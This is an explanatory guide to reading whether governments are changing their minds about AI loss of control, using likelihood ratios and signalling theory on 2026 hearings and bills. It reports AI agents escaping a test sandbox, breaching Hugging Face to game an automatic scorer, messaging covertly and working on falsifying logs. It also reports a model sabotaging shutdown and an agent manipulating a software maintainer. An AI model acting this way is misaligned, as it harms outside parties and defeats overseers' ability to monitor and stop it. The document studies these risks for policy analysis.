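# How to tell whether governments are changing their minds about losing control of AI

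## What it means for a government to change its mind about loss of control

Governments that worry about advanced artificial intelligence have two different worries. People may use an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers or designing a pathogen. Or the system may do something its makers never intended, and they may be unable to stop it. Researchers call the second danger loss of control. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines cleverer than people and the difficulty of controlling them. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI".

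A hearing shows that senators are interested in loss of control. It is much harder to tell whether they, or anyone else in government, think it more likely or more serious than they did a year ago. Officials rarely announce that they have changed their minds, and they often act for several reasons. Outsiders have to rely on evidence such as speeches, bills, budgets and leaks, which is easy to misread without clear definitions.

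### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or follows rules other than those its developers intended. Loss of control means that a system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse what it does. A model can be misaligned without any loss of control, for example if the computer it is stored on is switched off. Misuse means that people use an AI system as a tool to do harm.

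Definitions of loss of control vary. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses almost the same one as above. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, compared the definitions in use and found that some cover failures already happening while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposed three degrees instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two officials who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about whether loss of control is a present or distant problem, because they define it differently.

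The first case is a criminal who uses a model to hack. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity executive at the hearing described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Although the AI system did much of the work, this was misuse because it did what the attacker wanted.

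The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which take long series of actions without a person approving each one, and turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July and identified itself as the source two days later.

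In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been after the answers to the test. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), then spent six days at the company going through the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fake a pass. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical. They also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, they were trying to fool the automatic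 scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

This was plainly misalignment, since OpenAI had asked for hacking only inside the test and called what happened unintended. Whether it was also loss of control depends on how the term is used. The agents certainly exceeded their authorised limits, but Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI afterwards deactivated the research model that had done most of it. Until then, the problem was mostly that OpenAI didn't realise what was happening. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged odd behaviour by agents in an earlier run of the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that the run need not stop, as OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report. An operator who could shut a system down but sees no reason to is better placed than one who tries to and can't. "A temporary loss of control" seems a fair description, though someone who reserves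 the term for irreversible cases would call it a near miss.

If spies copy a model out of a company's computers, the company has lost control of it in the everyday sense, and officials may well say so. But a thief who can run the model and switch it off is its new operator, and whatever he does with it is misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats theft as misuse. It also describes a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out. When a senator warns about "losing control" of American AI, it helps to find out whether he thinks other people would then control it or no one would.

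### Why the distinction matters for policy

The two fears call for different remedies. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues propose keeping dangerous abilities away from dangerous people by protecting the model from theft, vetting users, training the model to refuse harmful requests and watching for suspicious ones. Against misalignment, they propose better supervision during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider by limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Both plans include monitoring and access limits, but these are aimed at customers in the first and at the model in the second. Vetting customers would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the user was OpenAI.

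The remedies for loss of control and misuse can even conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what people want can also do what malicious people want. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, and their argument concerns future systems far more general than today's. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a government that is "tough on AI risk" is tough on both.

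A strict, vigorously enforced law on releasing AI models could still do very little about what models do inside the laboratories that build them. For example, before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before public release. After the disclosure, he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it. Warner also asked for government visibility "throughout the process", which might have.

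### Attention, belief and action

The other relevant event of 2026 came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and warned on X that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity to leave.

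Current Anthropic employees backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on supervising very capable systems, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both replies. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and the article also included critics' view that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them.

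The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but it fits Coxon poorly, given what he gave up. A better reason for caution is that the estimates were not new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. The July breach was an observed event with logs that outsiders could inspect, but the September warning was a prediction from people who see unreleased models, so how much officials should learn from it depends on how much they trust those people.

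Officials reacted to both events, and distinguishing attention, belief and action helps in interpreting their reactions. Attention is how much time an official spends on a subject and how much they talk about it. Belief is how likely and how serious they think the danger is. Action is what they do with the powers of their office. Updating is a change in belief because of new evidence. Outsiders are trying to detect updating, but they can directly observe only attention and action.

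Attention, belief and action can each occur without the other two. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, which doesn't show what he concluded. A minister might have decided years ago that the danger was real but worked on hospitals ever since, so outsiders would see no sign of her belief. A government might order AI companies to secure their computers against foreign spies. That would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out, but the people who wrote the order may never have considered this.

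A senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" about Coxon. But the same lawmaker supported a new select committee on AI because it would save the lawmaker's own staff from having to learn the subject. Counting that committee's supporters as converts would wrongly include this lawmaker.

Many officials may also have had no opinion to change. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran two simulated crises involving loss of control in 2025 and concluded that policymakers lacked a general awareness of what it was. An official who first mentions the subject in 2026 may therefore have only just learned about it, rather than changed their mind.

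### Whose mind?

A government is made up of people with different information and powers, so "Washington is waking up to AI risk" usually means that a particular person is. The same paper treats the mention of loss of control in a September 2025 bill as showing that policymakers now regard it as a genuine national security concern. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced that bill, so it is good evidence of their views but weaker evidence of what policymakers in general think.

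These are the people whose views count for most, and what they can decide. The details are American, but most countries have close equivalents.

| Who | What they can decide | What they cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government and close advisers | Give orders to agencies, set priorities, negotiate with other countries | Pass a statute or vote the money |
| Intelligence agencies | What to collect, what to tell leaders and how confidently | Write general rules for companies |
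| Technical institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models | Which dangers to test for, and how to report the results | In most cases, block a release |
| Committee chairs | Which hearings to hold, which witnesses to call, which bills to take up | Bring a bill to a vote of the whole chamber |
| Budget officials and the legislators who approve spending | How many people and machines an agency gets | Set the policy those people carry out |

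In the United States, the views of party leaders also matter, because they control what reaches a vote. In the week of Coxon's warning, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, while the Speaker of the House planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. The Speaker's opinion was more useful for forecasting federal law than all of theirs. But the people who run and fund CAISI have views that matter more than either when forecasting what it will test next year.

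### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator is a kind of event, specified in advance, that would be evidence that a government is changing its mind. A signal is an actual instance of an indicator, with a date and a source. The distinction comes from military intelligence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how American analysts in the Cold War listed things to watch for, such as troop deployments and build-ups of equipment, and then looked for them. The researchers apply this method to the behaviour of AI systems, but it also works for that of governments. Writing the list first matters because, once a law has passed, it is easy to find an earlier hearing that seems to have foreshadowed it.

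A leading indicator tends to appear before binding action, and a lagging indicator appears after it. Binding action means a law, rule or order that requires AI developers to do or stop something and carries a penalty. If a legislature tells an agency to develop a test for whether models resist being shut down, that is a leading indicator, because it may come well before any law requiring developers to pass the test. The first fine for failing the test would be a lagging indicator, confirming a change that was already well known.

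Whether an event is a leading or lagging indicator depends on what one wants to forecast. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal officials order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The bill is a weak leading indicator of future law, but a lagging indicator of its sponsors' beliefs, since they had made up their minds before they proposed it. Lieu may have done so long before, as he was already among the House Democrats pressing hardest for AI regulation. Moran's sponsorship is more informative because he is a Republican who wrote in September that "we need AI to flourish".

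Earlier signs that a government is changing its mind are less reliable. Speeches come first, but they take little effort and most are not followed by action. Governments seldom grant money or legal powers without meaning to, but these come later, when there is less left to forecast. A useful leading indicator has to come early and also be uncommon in cases where no rule follows. Expressions of concern from members of Congress easily meet the first condition, but after September 2026 they were far too common to meet the second.

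## How to judge what a signal is worth

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's warning, but their statements were weak evidence that they had changed their minds about loss of control. Some may have, while others were worried about hackers or had reporters waiting outside their offices, and would have said much the same thing.

Intelligence analysts use the term "diagnosticity" for how well evidence separates one explanation from another. Heuer (1999) explains the idea with a fever in "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses", a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, his collected advice to CIA analysts. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. General alarm about AI is similarly poor evidence that a government is worried about losing control in particular.

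The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a signal is. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the official is changing their mind, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are not. A ratio of 1 means the signal is no evidence either way. To use the ratio, an analyst writes down the indicators in advance, lists the other explanations, estimates how probable the signal is under each, and revises the original estimate of how likely it is that the official is changing their mind.

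### Writing the indicators down

The analyst first needs a claim precise enough to be shown wrong, such as "This senator thinks loss of control is more likely or more serious than she did on 1 July 2026", rather than "Washington is taking AI seriously". The indicators should be specific enough that two people who disagree about the senator would still agree on whether an indicator had occurred. They would agree on whether she had asked a witness if the company could have stopped its own agents, but could easily disagree on whether she had shown more interest in safety.

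Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew up their list for AI systems at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They call a documented case of an indicator an indication, which is the equivalent of a signal. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
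- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drift, in which a model's alignment wears away during use

Self-preservation, for example, is an indicator. One matching indication is a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

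The framework then sorts the accumulated indications into levels.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
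| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

In February 2026 the paper took no position on the current level. In August the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three sets of incidents at Level 2. The first was the Hugging Face breach. The second came from Anthropic, which searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude got into the live systems of outside organisations. The third came from a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

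The think tank found three indicators in that last case: deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. If its table is read literally, these findings meet one condition listed under Level 3 and another under Level 4. Its analysts may have had good reasons for choosing Level 2, since the British testers found no resulting harm. But another reader could apply the same table and choose a higher level, and anyone who writes indicators for governments should expect similar disagreements.

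Level 2 describes what models have done and doesn't cover what any official thinks about it. A rise in the level gives officials a reason to change their minds, so it may justify a somewhat higher starting estimate of the chance that they have, but it isn't a signal that they have done so.

The method also has to change when it is applied to governments. A log of an agent disabling a shutdown script records the worrying behaviour itself, whereas a speech is only indirect evidence of what a government believes. Those beliefs can also reverse, particularly when an election replaces the people who held them, so it is better to track them with a probability that can fall as easily as it rises than with a series of escalating warning levels.

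### Stating the other explanations

Heuer thought most analysts start with the explanation they find most plausible and check whether the evidence supports it. It usually does, but the same evidence often supports the alternatives equally well. His remedy is a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis.

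He illustrated this with invented evidence about a question from 1993, whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein had no value, because he might promise retaliation or rule it out whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were useful evidence, since they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

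Four rival explanations come up repeatedly when governments act on AI. Each would produce some signals anyway and seldom produce others.

| Explanation | What it would produce anyway | What it would seldom produce |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse only: officials fear hackers and terrorists, and their view of loss of control hasn't changed | Cyber and biological tests, vetting of users | Tests of whether a model resists shutdown |
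| Political positioning: officials want to look vigilant | Speeches, letters, bills with no prospects | Quiet work that no voter will notice |
| Rivalry with China: officials want to keep American technology from Beijing | Export controls, protection against theft | Limits that slow American laboratories |
| Industry lobbying: companies want rules that suit them | Duties that large companies already meet | Duties that those companies oppose |

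A senator may be changing her mind and campaigning at the same time, so evidence that she is campaigning doesn't show that her beliefs are unchanged. The comparison is between the case where she has changed her mind, whatever else she wants, and the case where she hasn't. The four rival explanations describe how the signal could arise in the second case.

Suppose that an invented senator introduces a bill requiring developers to test whether their models resist being shut down. If she hasn't updated, the analyst might give misuse a 50% chance of being her main motive, positioning 25%, China 15% and lobbying 10%. The analyst then estimates how likely each motive is to produce such a bill within a year, say 5%, 20%, 5% and 10% respectively. The probability of the bill without updating is the weighted average:

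(0.50 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0925, or about 9%

If the analyst thinks a senator who had changed their mind would have a 28% chance of introducing the bill, the likelihood ratio is 28 divided by 9.25, or about 3. All these figures are illustrative judgements.

The calculation helps even if nobody trusts the exact figures. More than half of the 9% comes from political positioning, so the analyst should next find out whether the senator is using the bill in her campaign. The calculation also shows that a signal can be informative even if it is unlikely under every explanation. Most senators who had changed their minds would not introduce this bill, but those who hadn't would be even less likely to do so.

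### Updating the estimate

Bayes' rule says how far a signal should move an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The usual form of Bayes' rule finds the probability of updating given the signal by multiplying the prior probability of updating by the probability of the signal given updating, then dividing by the overall probability of the signal. The same formula holds for not updating. Dividing the first result by the second cancels the overall probability of the signal, which is the hardest part to estimate, and leaves the multiplication above. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

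Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the senator has updated and then sees three signals. The ratios are again illustrative judgements.

| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| She says in a speech that America must not lose control of AI | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| She asks a witness whether the company could have stopped its agents | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
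| She introduces the bill on shutdown tests | 3 | 1.50 | 60% |

The speech gets a ratio of 1 because a senator thinking only of China would be just as likely to give it.

Multiplying all three ratios assumes that each signal adds new information. If the Hugging Face breach prompted both the question and the bill, they overlap. A senator whose staff had prepared her to question a witness about the breach would be more likely to introduce a bill about it, whatever she believed. The analyst might judge that the two together are worth 3.5 instead of 6, which means that after the question has doubled the odds, the bill multiplies them by only 1.75. The odds are then 0.25 × 3.5, or 0.875, and the probability is 47%. Accounting for the shared origin changes the analyst's estimate from the senator having probably updated to her being slightly more likely not to have.

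### Costly signals and cheap talk

An official who wants to look worried can easily say so. In the 1970s, the economist Michael Spence worked out when an act can be more convincing than words. His best-known example was education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier to get one. If everyone had to spend the same money and effort on a degree and got the same benefit from it, employers could not use it to tell who was able.

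Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applied the idea to leaders who want other states to believe them. Leaders can sink costs by spending up front, for example to mobilise troops. They can also tie their hands by making sure they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because their own public will punish them. A government sinks costs when it builds a laboratory for testing AI, and a president ties his hands when he promises on television to shut down any model that escapes its test environment.

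Slantchev, who also studies how states signal in a crisis, argues that military actions do both at once. A law that creates an agency does too, because it spends money and gives critics grounds to complain if the agency does nothing. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost, instalment costs and reducible costs. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs could do so when they were low. Credibility depends on what the audience believes, and the audience can be wrong, but the result is still a reason not to be impressed by a token budget just because it involves money.

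A large commitment of money or effort mostly helps rule out political positioning. It shows that an official is serious, but not which risk worries them. Spending a billion dollars to protect power stations from AI-assisted hackers would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for concern about loss of control, because an official who feared only misuse would be just as likely to do the same. The senator's question to the witness was free, but it was stronger evidence, since someone thinking only about hackers has little reason to ask whether a company could stop its own agents. To rule out the possibility that an official is worried only about misuse, an analyst has to look at what the money or the rule is for.

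Even statements that the speaker risks nothing by making can be informative. Economists call them cheap talk, and Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the theory to a paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that such talk can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are more closely aligned. For example, a testing official has little reason to mislead a colleague in an allied government about which experiments to run first, because both need the experiments to work, but has an obvious reason to exaggerate when asking the finance ministry for money.

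Grabo, who spent 30 years as an American analyst whose job was to warn of attacks, reached a similar view in *Warning Intelligence*. She found political signs much more ambiguous than military ones. Analysts can't count them as they count tanks, a government needs to give few of them before it attacks, and they are easier to fake. A government's past habits may not help either. The Soviet Union hid its intentions when it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, but was open about its concern before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Grabo considered a sudden, massive build-up of forces better evidence, because governments don't normally go to that trouble in a crisis unless they expect to use them.

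Grabo still thought that analysts would misread troop movements unless they understood the political decision behind them. Speeches about AI likewise help analysts interpret what governments do. A budget line for "AI evaluation" could pay for almost any kind of test, but what the minister said when she asked for the money may show which kind she had in mind.

### Common errors and their remedies

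Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. Grabo warned of "false confirmation", in which seemingly independent sources repeat information from the same origin. If one congressional aide briefs four newspapers, their four articles are one signal. Similarly, an incident as large as the Hugging Face breach can produce letters, hearings and bills that look like a broad change of opinion. An analyst can avoid double counting by recording where each signal came from, grouping those with a common origin and giving each group one ratio. That ratio can be higher than the strongest signal's ratio, but it should usually be lower than the product of all the ratios in the group.

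Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, is harder to notice. The analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to counter it by making analysts consider alternatives and rate each piece of evidence against all of them (Dhami et al., 2019). Heuer also told analysts to concentrate on evidence that might disprove a hypothesis, because many facts will support almost any reasonable one. He admitted that no procedure guarantees a correct answer.

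His grid can't correct for evidence that the analyst never collected. Someone who searches congressional transcripts for "loss of control" will find only the hearings where it came up. It is better to choose the hearings first and also record those where a worried senator had an obvious chance to raise the subject and didn't. The analyst should also write down in advance what would lower the estimate, such as an agency dropping a planned test of shutdown resistance. A colleague who doubts that the government is changing its mind is a good person to estimate how often the signal would appear even if it weren't.

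A government's silence about losing control of AI is easy to mistake for disbelief. Heuer discusses a similar mistake over India's 1998 nuclear tests. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test in the near term, but if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no evidence. He advises anyone about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true.

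The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal, including silence, should change an estimate. Suppose an intelligence agency that had changed its mind about losing control of AI would have a 30% chance of saying so publicly within six months, and one that hadn't would have a 10% chance of making a similar statement. The ratio for silence is 70 divided by 90, or 0.78, which lowers a 20% estimate that the agency has changed its mind to only 16%. For a legislator who talks constantly about AI, the chance of mentioning loss of control might be, say, 90% if she had changed her mind and 30% if she hadn't. The ratio for her silence is 10 divided by 70, or 0.14, which lowers the same estimate to 3%.

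A signal can also lose value as officials learn which words please observers. If campaigners and journalists praise anyone who says "loss of control", more officials will say it, including those who are thinking about hackers. If the phrase at first appears in 30% of speeches by officials who have changed their minds and 10% of speeches by those who haven't, the ratio is 3. If the second figure rises to 25%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the phrase is nearly worthless as evidence. Analysts should re-estimate the ratios for popular phrases every few months and give more weight to details that are hard to imitate, such as instructions to staff about what to test. Keeping part of the list of signals private also helps, although it makes the results harder for others to check.

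### Whether the numbers are only guesses

A critic can fairly say that a likelihood ratio of 3 is a guess, and that multiplying guesses makes them look more scientific than they are. Governments have hardly ever changed their minds about loss of control and then introduced a shutdown bill, so nobody can count how often one follows the other, the way a doctor can count how many patients with an illness have a fever.

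The ratios are guesses, and arithmetic adds no evidence to them. But an analyst who writes that a senator is "probably" convinced has made the same guesses without showing them. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. Writing the ratios down lets a critic see which step to dispute. Two people who disagree about the senator may find they agree about her question to the witness and differ only over how often ambitious senators introduce hopeless bills, which they can research.

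Giving a range for each signal's worth guards against false precision. If the senator's question could be worth from 1.5 to 3 and her bill from 2 to 5, the final probability lies between 43% and 79%, assuming that the two signals are independent. In that case, the evidence has clearly raised the estimate but hasn't settled whether she has changed her mind.

The objection is strongest against the starting estimate. With the ratios of 1, 2 and 3, someone who starts at 5% ends at 24%, and one who starts at 40% ends at 80%. No record of past cases shows which of them is right. They can still agree that the signals multiplied the odds by six, so it is better to publish the starting estimate and the ratios separately.

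### A scoring sheet

A small set of ratios is enough for most purposes, since few people can tell a signal worth 3 from one worth 3.4. The ratios in the examples are illustrative, and the same act may deserve a different ratio when a different person does it.

| Ratio | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Moderate evidence against updating | An agency cancels its tests of shutdown resistance but keeps its cyber tests |
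| 1 | No evidence | A legislator says that AI is dangerous |
| 2 | Weak | A legislator asks, unprompted, whether a company could stop its own agents |
| 3 | Moderate | A legislator introduces a bill on shutdown tests |
| 5 | Strong | A government pays for permanent staff to study how to contain AI agents |
| 10 | Very strong | A leader abandons a popular policy at real political cost and gives loss of control as the reason |

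The sheet below scores the invented senator's bill after the analyst has counted her question to the witness. A signal that wasn't on the list in advance can still count, but the analyst should use the ratio closest to 1 in its range.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The senator thinks loss of control more likely or more serious than she did on 1 July 2026 |
| Estimate before this signal | 33% |
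| Signal, date and source | Bill requiring shutdown tests, introduced in October 2026, read in full |
| On the list in advance? | Yes, since August |
| Origin, and other signals that share it | The Hugging Face breach; her question to the witness |
| Strongest rival explanation | Political positioning |
| Cost, and who bears it | Some staff time, little political risk |
| Content that misuse would not explain | The test applies even when every user is honest |
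| Likelihood ratio: low, central, high | 1.25, 1.75, 2.5 |
| New estimate: low, central, high | 38%, 47%, 56% |
| What would lower it again | She trades the shutdown test for a rule on vetting users |

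## Reading hearings and public statements

Most entries on a scoring sheet for American officials will come from hearings and public statements, because Congress publishes transcripts and journalists report much of the rest. This evidence is easy to overrate. One senator can hold a hearing even if no colleague agrees, and a president can dismiss a danger in public while his staff prepare for it.

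### What to record about a hearing

A congressional committee can normally write bills only on subjects within its jurisdiction, so a hearing on AI liability is more likely to lead to legislation if the committee that handles liability holds it. The chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses, so the hearing is mainly evidence of the chair's interests. Other members show their interests through their questions. A later bill, letter or subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents) shows that the interest continued after the hearing.

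An analyst could record the Senate's hearing on rogue AI like this:

| What to record | Hearing of 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Committee | Homeland Security subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census |
| Chair and senior minority member | Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri; Andy Kim, Democrat of New Jersey |
| Title | "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" |
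| Witnesses | The heads of METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models; a forecaster; a law professor; an executive from an industrial cybersecurity company |
| Invited but absent | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI |
| Members' main subjects | Liability, competition with China, mandatory safety standards, fraud, whether people can still follow AI reasoning |
| What followed | Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, announced a liability bill |

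Hawley's subcommittee is an unusual place for a hearing on AI agents, because a bill on liability for hacking would normally go to the Judiciary Committee and one on testing AI models probably to the Commerce Committee. But committees often hold hearings on subjects they can't legislate on. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) argues that they use these hearings to claim subjects from rival committees and to push those committees to act. A hearing on AI agents in Judiciary or Commerce would therefore be a more important signal than a second one under Hawley.

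Testimony is poor evidence of what the government believes, though the choice of witnesses shows what the chair wanted his colleagues to hear. Three of the five witnesses came from organisations that work on whether people can keep control of AI. The starkest warning came from Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that AI companies automate their own research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. People at those companies would then rely on AI-written explanations to understand what was going on. He expected misalignment to become harder to notice at the same time, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting better at hacking and so at hiding evidence.

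Kokotajlo asked Congress to make AI companies disclose more and cut the share of their computing power that goes into AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. A senator who took up the second request would probably be worried about loss of control, because slowing automated research does little to stop today's hackers. Neither of the bills that senators promoted at the hearing would require this cut.

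### What the senators asked

The senators' questions were more mixed than the title suggests. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. He wanted the agents' makers to pay for the damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, so it covers both loss of control and misuse.

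Paul Ohm, the law professor, went further and recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. Democrats on the panel put more emphasis on mandatory safety standards. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and only if there is still someone to sue. A senator's support for liability is therefore some evidence that he takes incidents like the Hugging Face breach seriously, but very little evidence that he expects an irreversible loss of control.

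The argument about China was also weak evidence of what speakers thought about losing control of AI. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. People can hold these views whether they think loss of control is likely or dismiss it as science fiction. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", which at least implies that carrying on has dangers too. Peters and Ernst had both already decided not to run again in 2026, so political positioning is a weaker explanation for what they said, but their views are also less useful for forecasting what the next Congress will do.

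In the most telling exchange, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents run wild. He then asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning it had already happened. A senator worried only about criminals has little reason to ask about this, because it matters mainly to people trying to supervise the model itself.

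Altman's absence is evidence about OpenAI rather than the Senate. Hawley said Altman had declined, while the company said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing. Hawley's pursuit of OpenAI's records is more revealing. In a letter dated 9 September, he announced an investigation of the breach and of "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He asked 16 questions and criticised OpenAI for continuing its tests after it had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The answers were due on 1 October, the day after the hearing. A subpoena for any missing answers would be stronger evidence of lasting concern than the letter or the hearing, because it would risk a long dispute that few voters would follow.

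### Congress after the September warnings

Solender reports that the dozens of members of Congress who called for urgent action after Coxon's warning were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Even 60 members would be only about 11% of the 535 who can vote. Their appeals also covered very different fears. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said warning bells were "ringing louder than they ever have" and demanded a classified briefing for all senators. According to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), he wanted it to cover the testing of frontier AI, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure. The last two topics are about rivals and hackers, while testing could concern almost any risk from AI.

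It was also seven weeks before an election. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Barack Obama had just advised Democrats to campaign on AI, and many of them described it as something they would deal with in 2027 if they won. Some surely meant it, but a Democrat with no particular view of loss of control also had a good reason to sound alarmed that month.

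The senior Democrat who privately thought Coxon was wrong said this was because people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, and others may share that reasoning. A warning of extinction may have made this lawmaker more skeptical. But the same lawmaker thought Congress needed to understand AI better, so we can't conclude that they dismissed every kind of loss of control.

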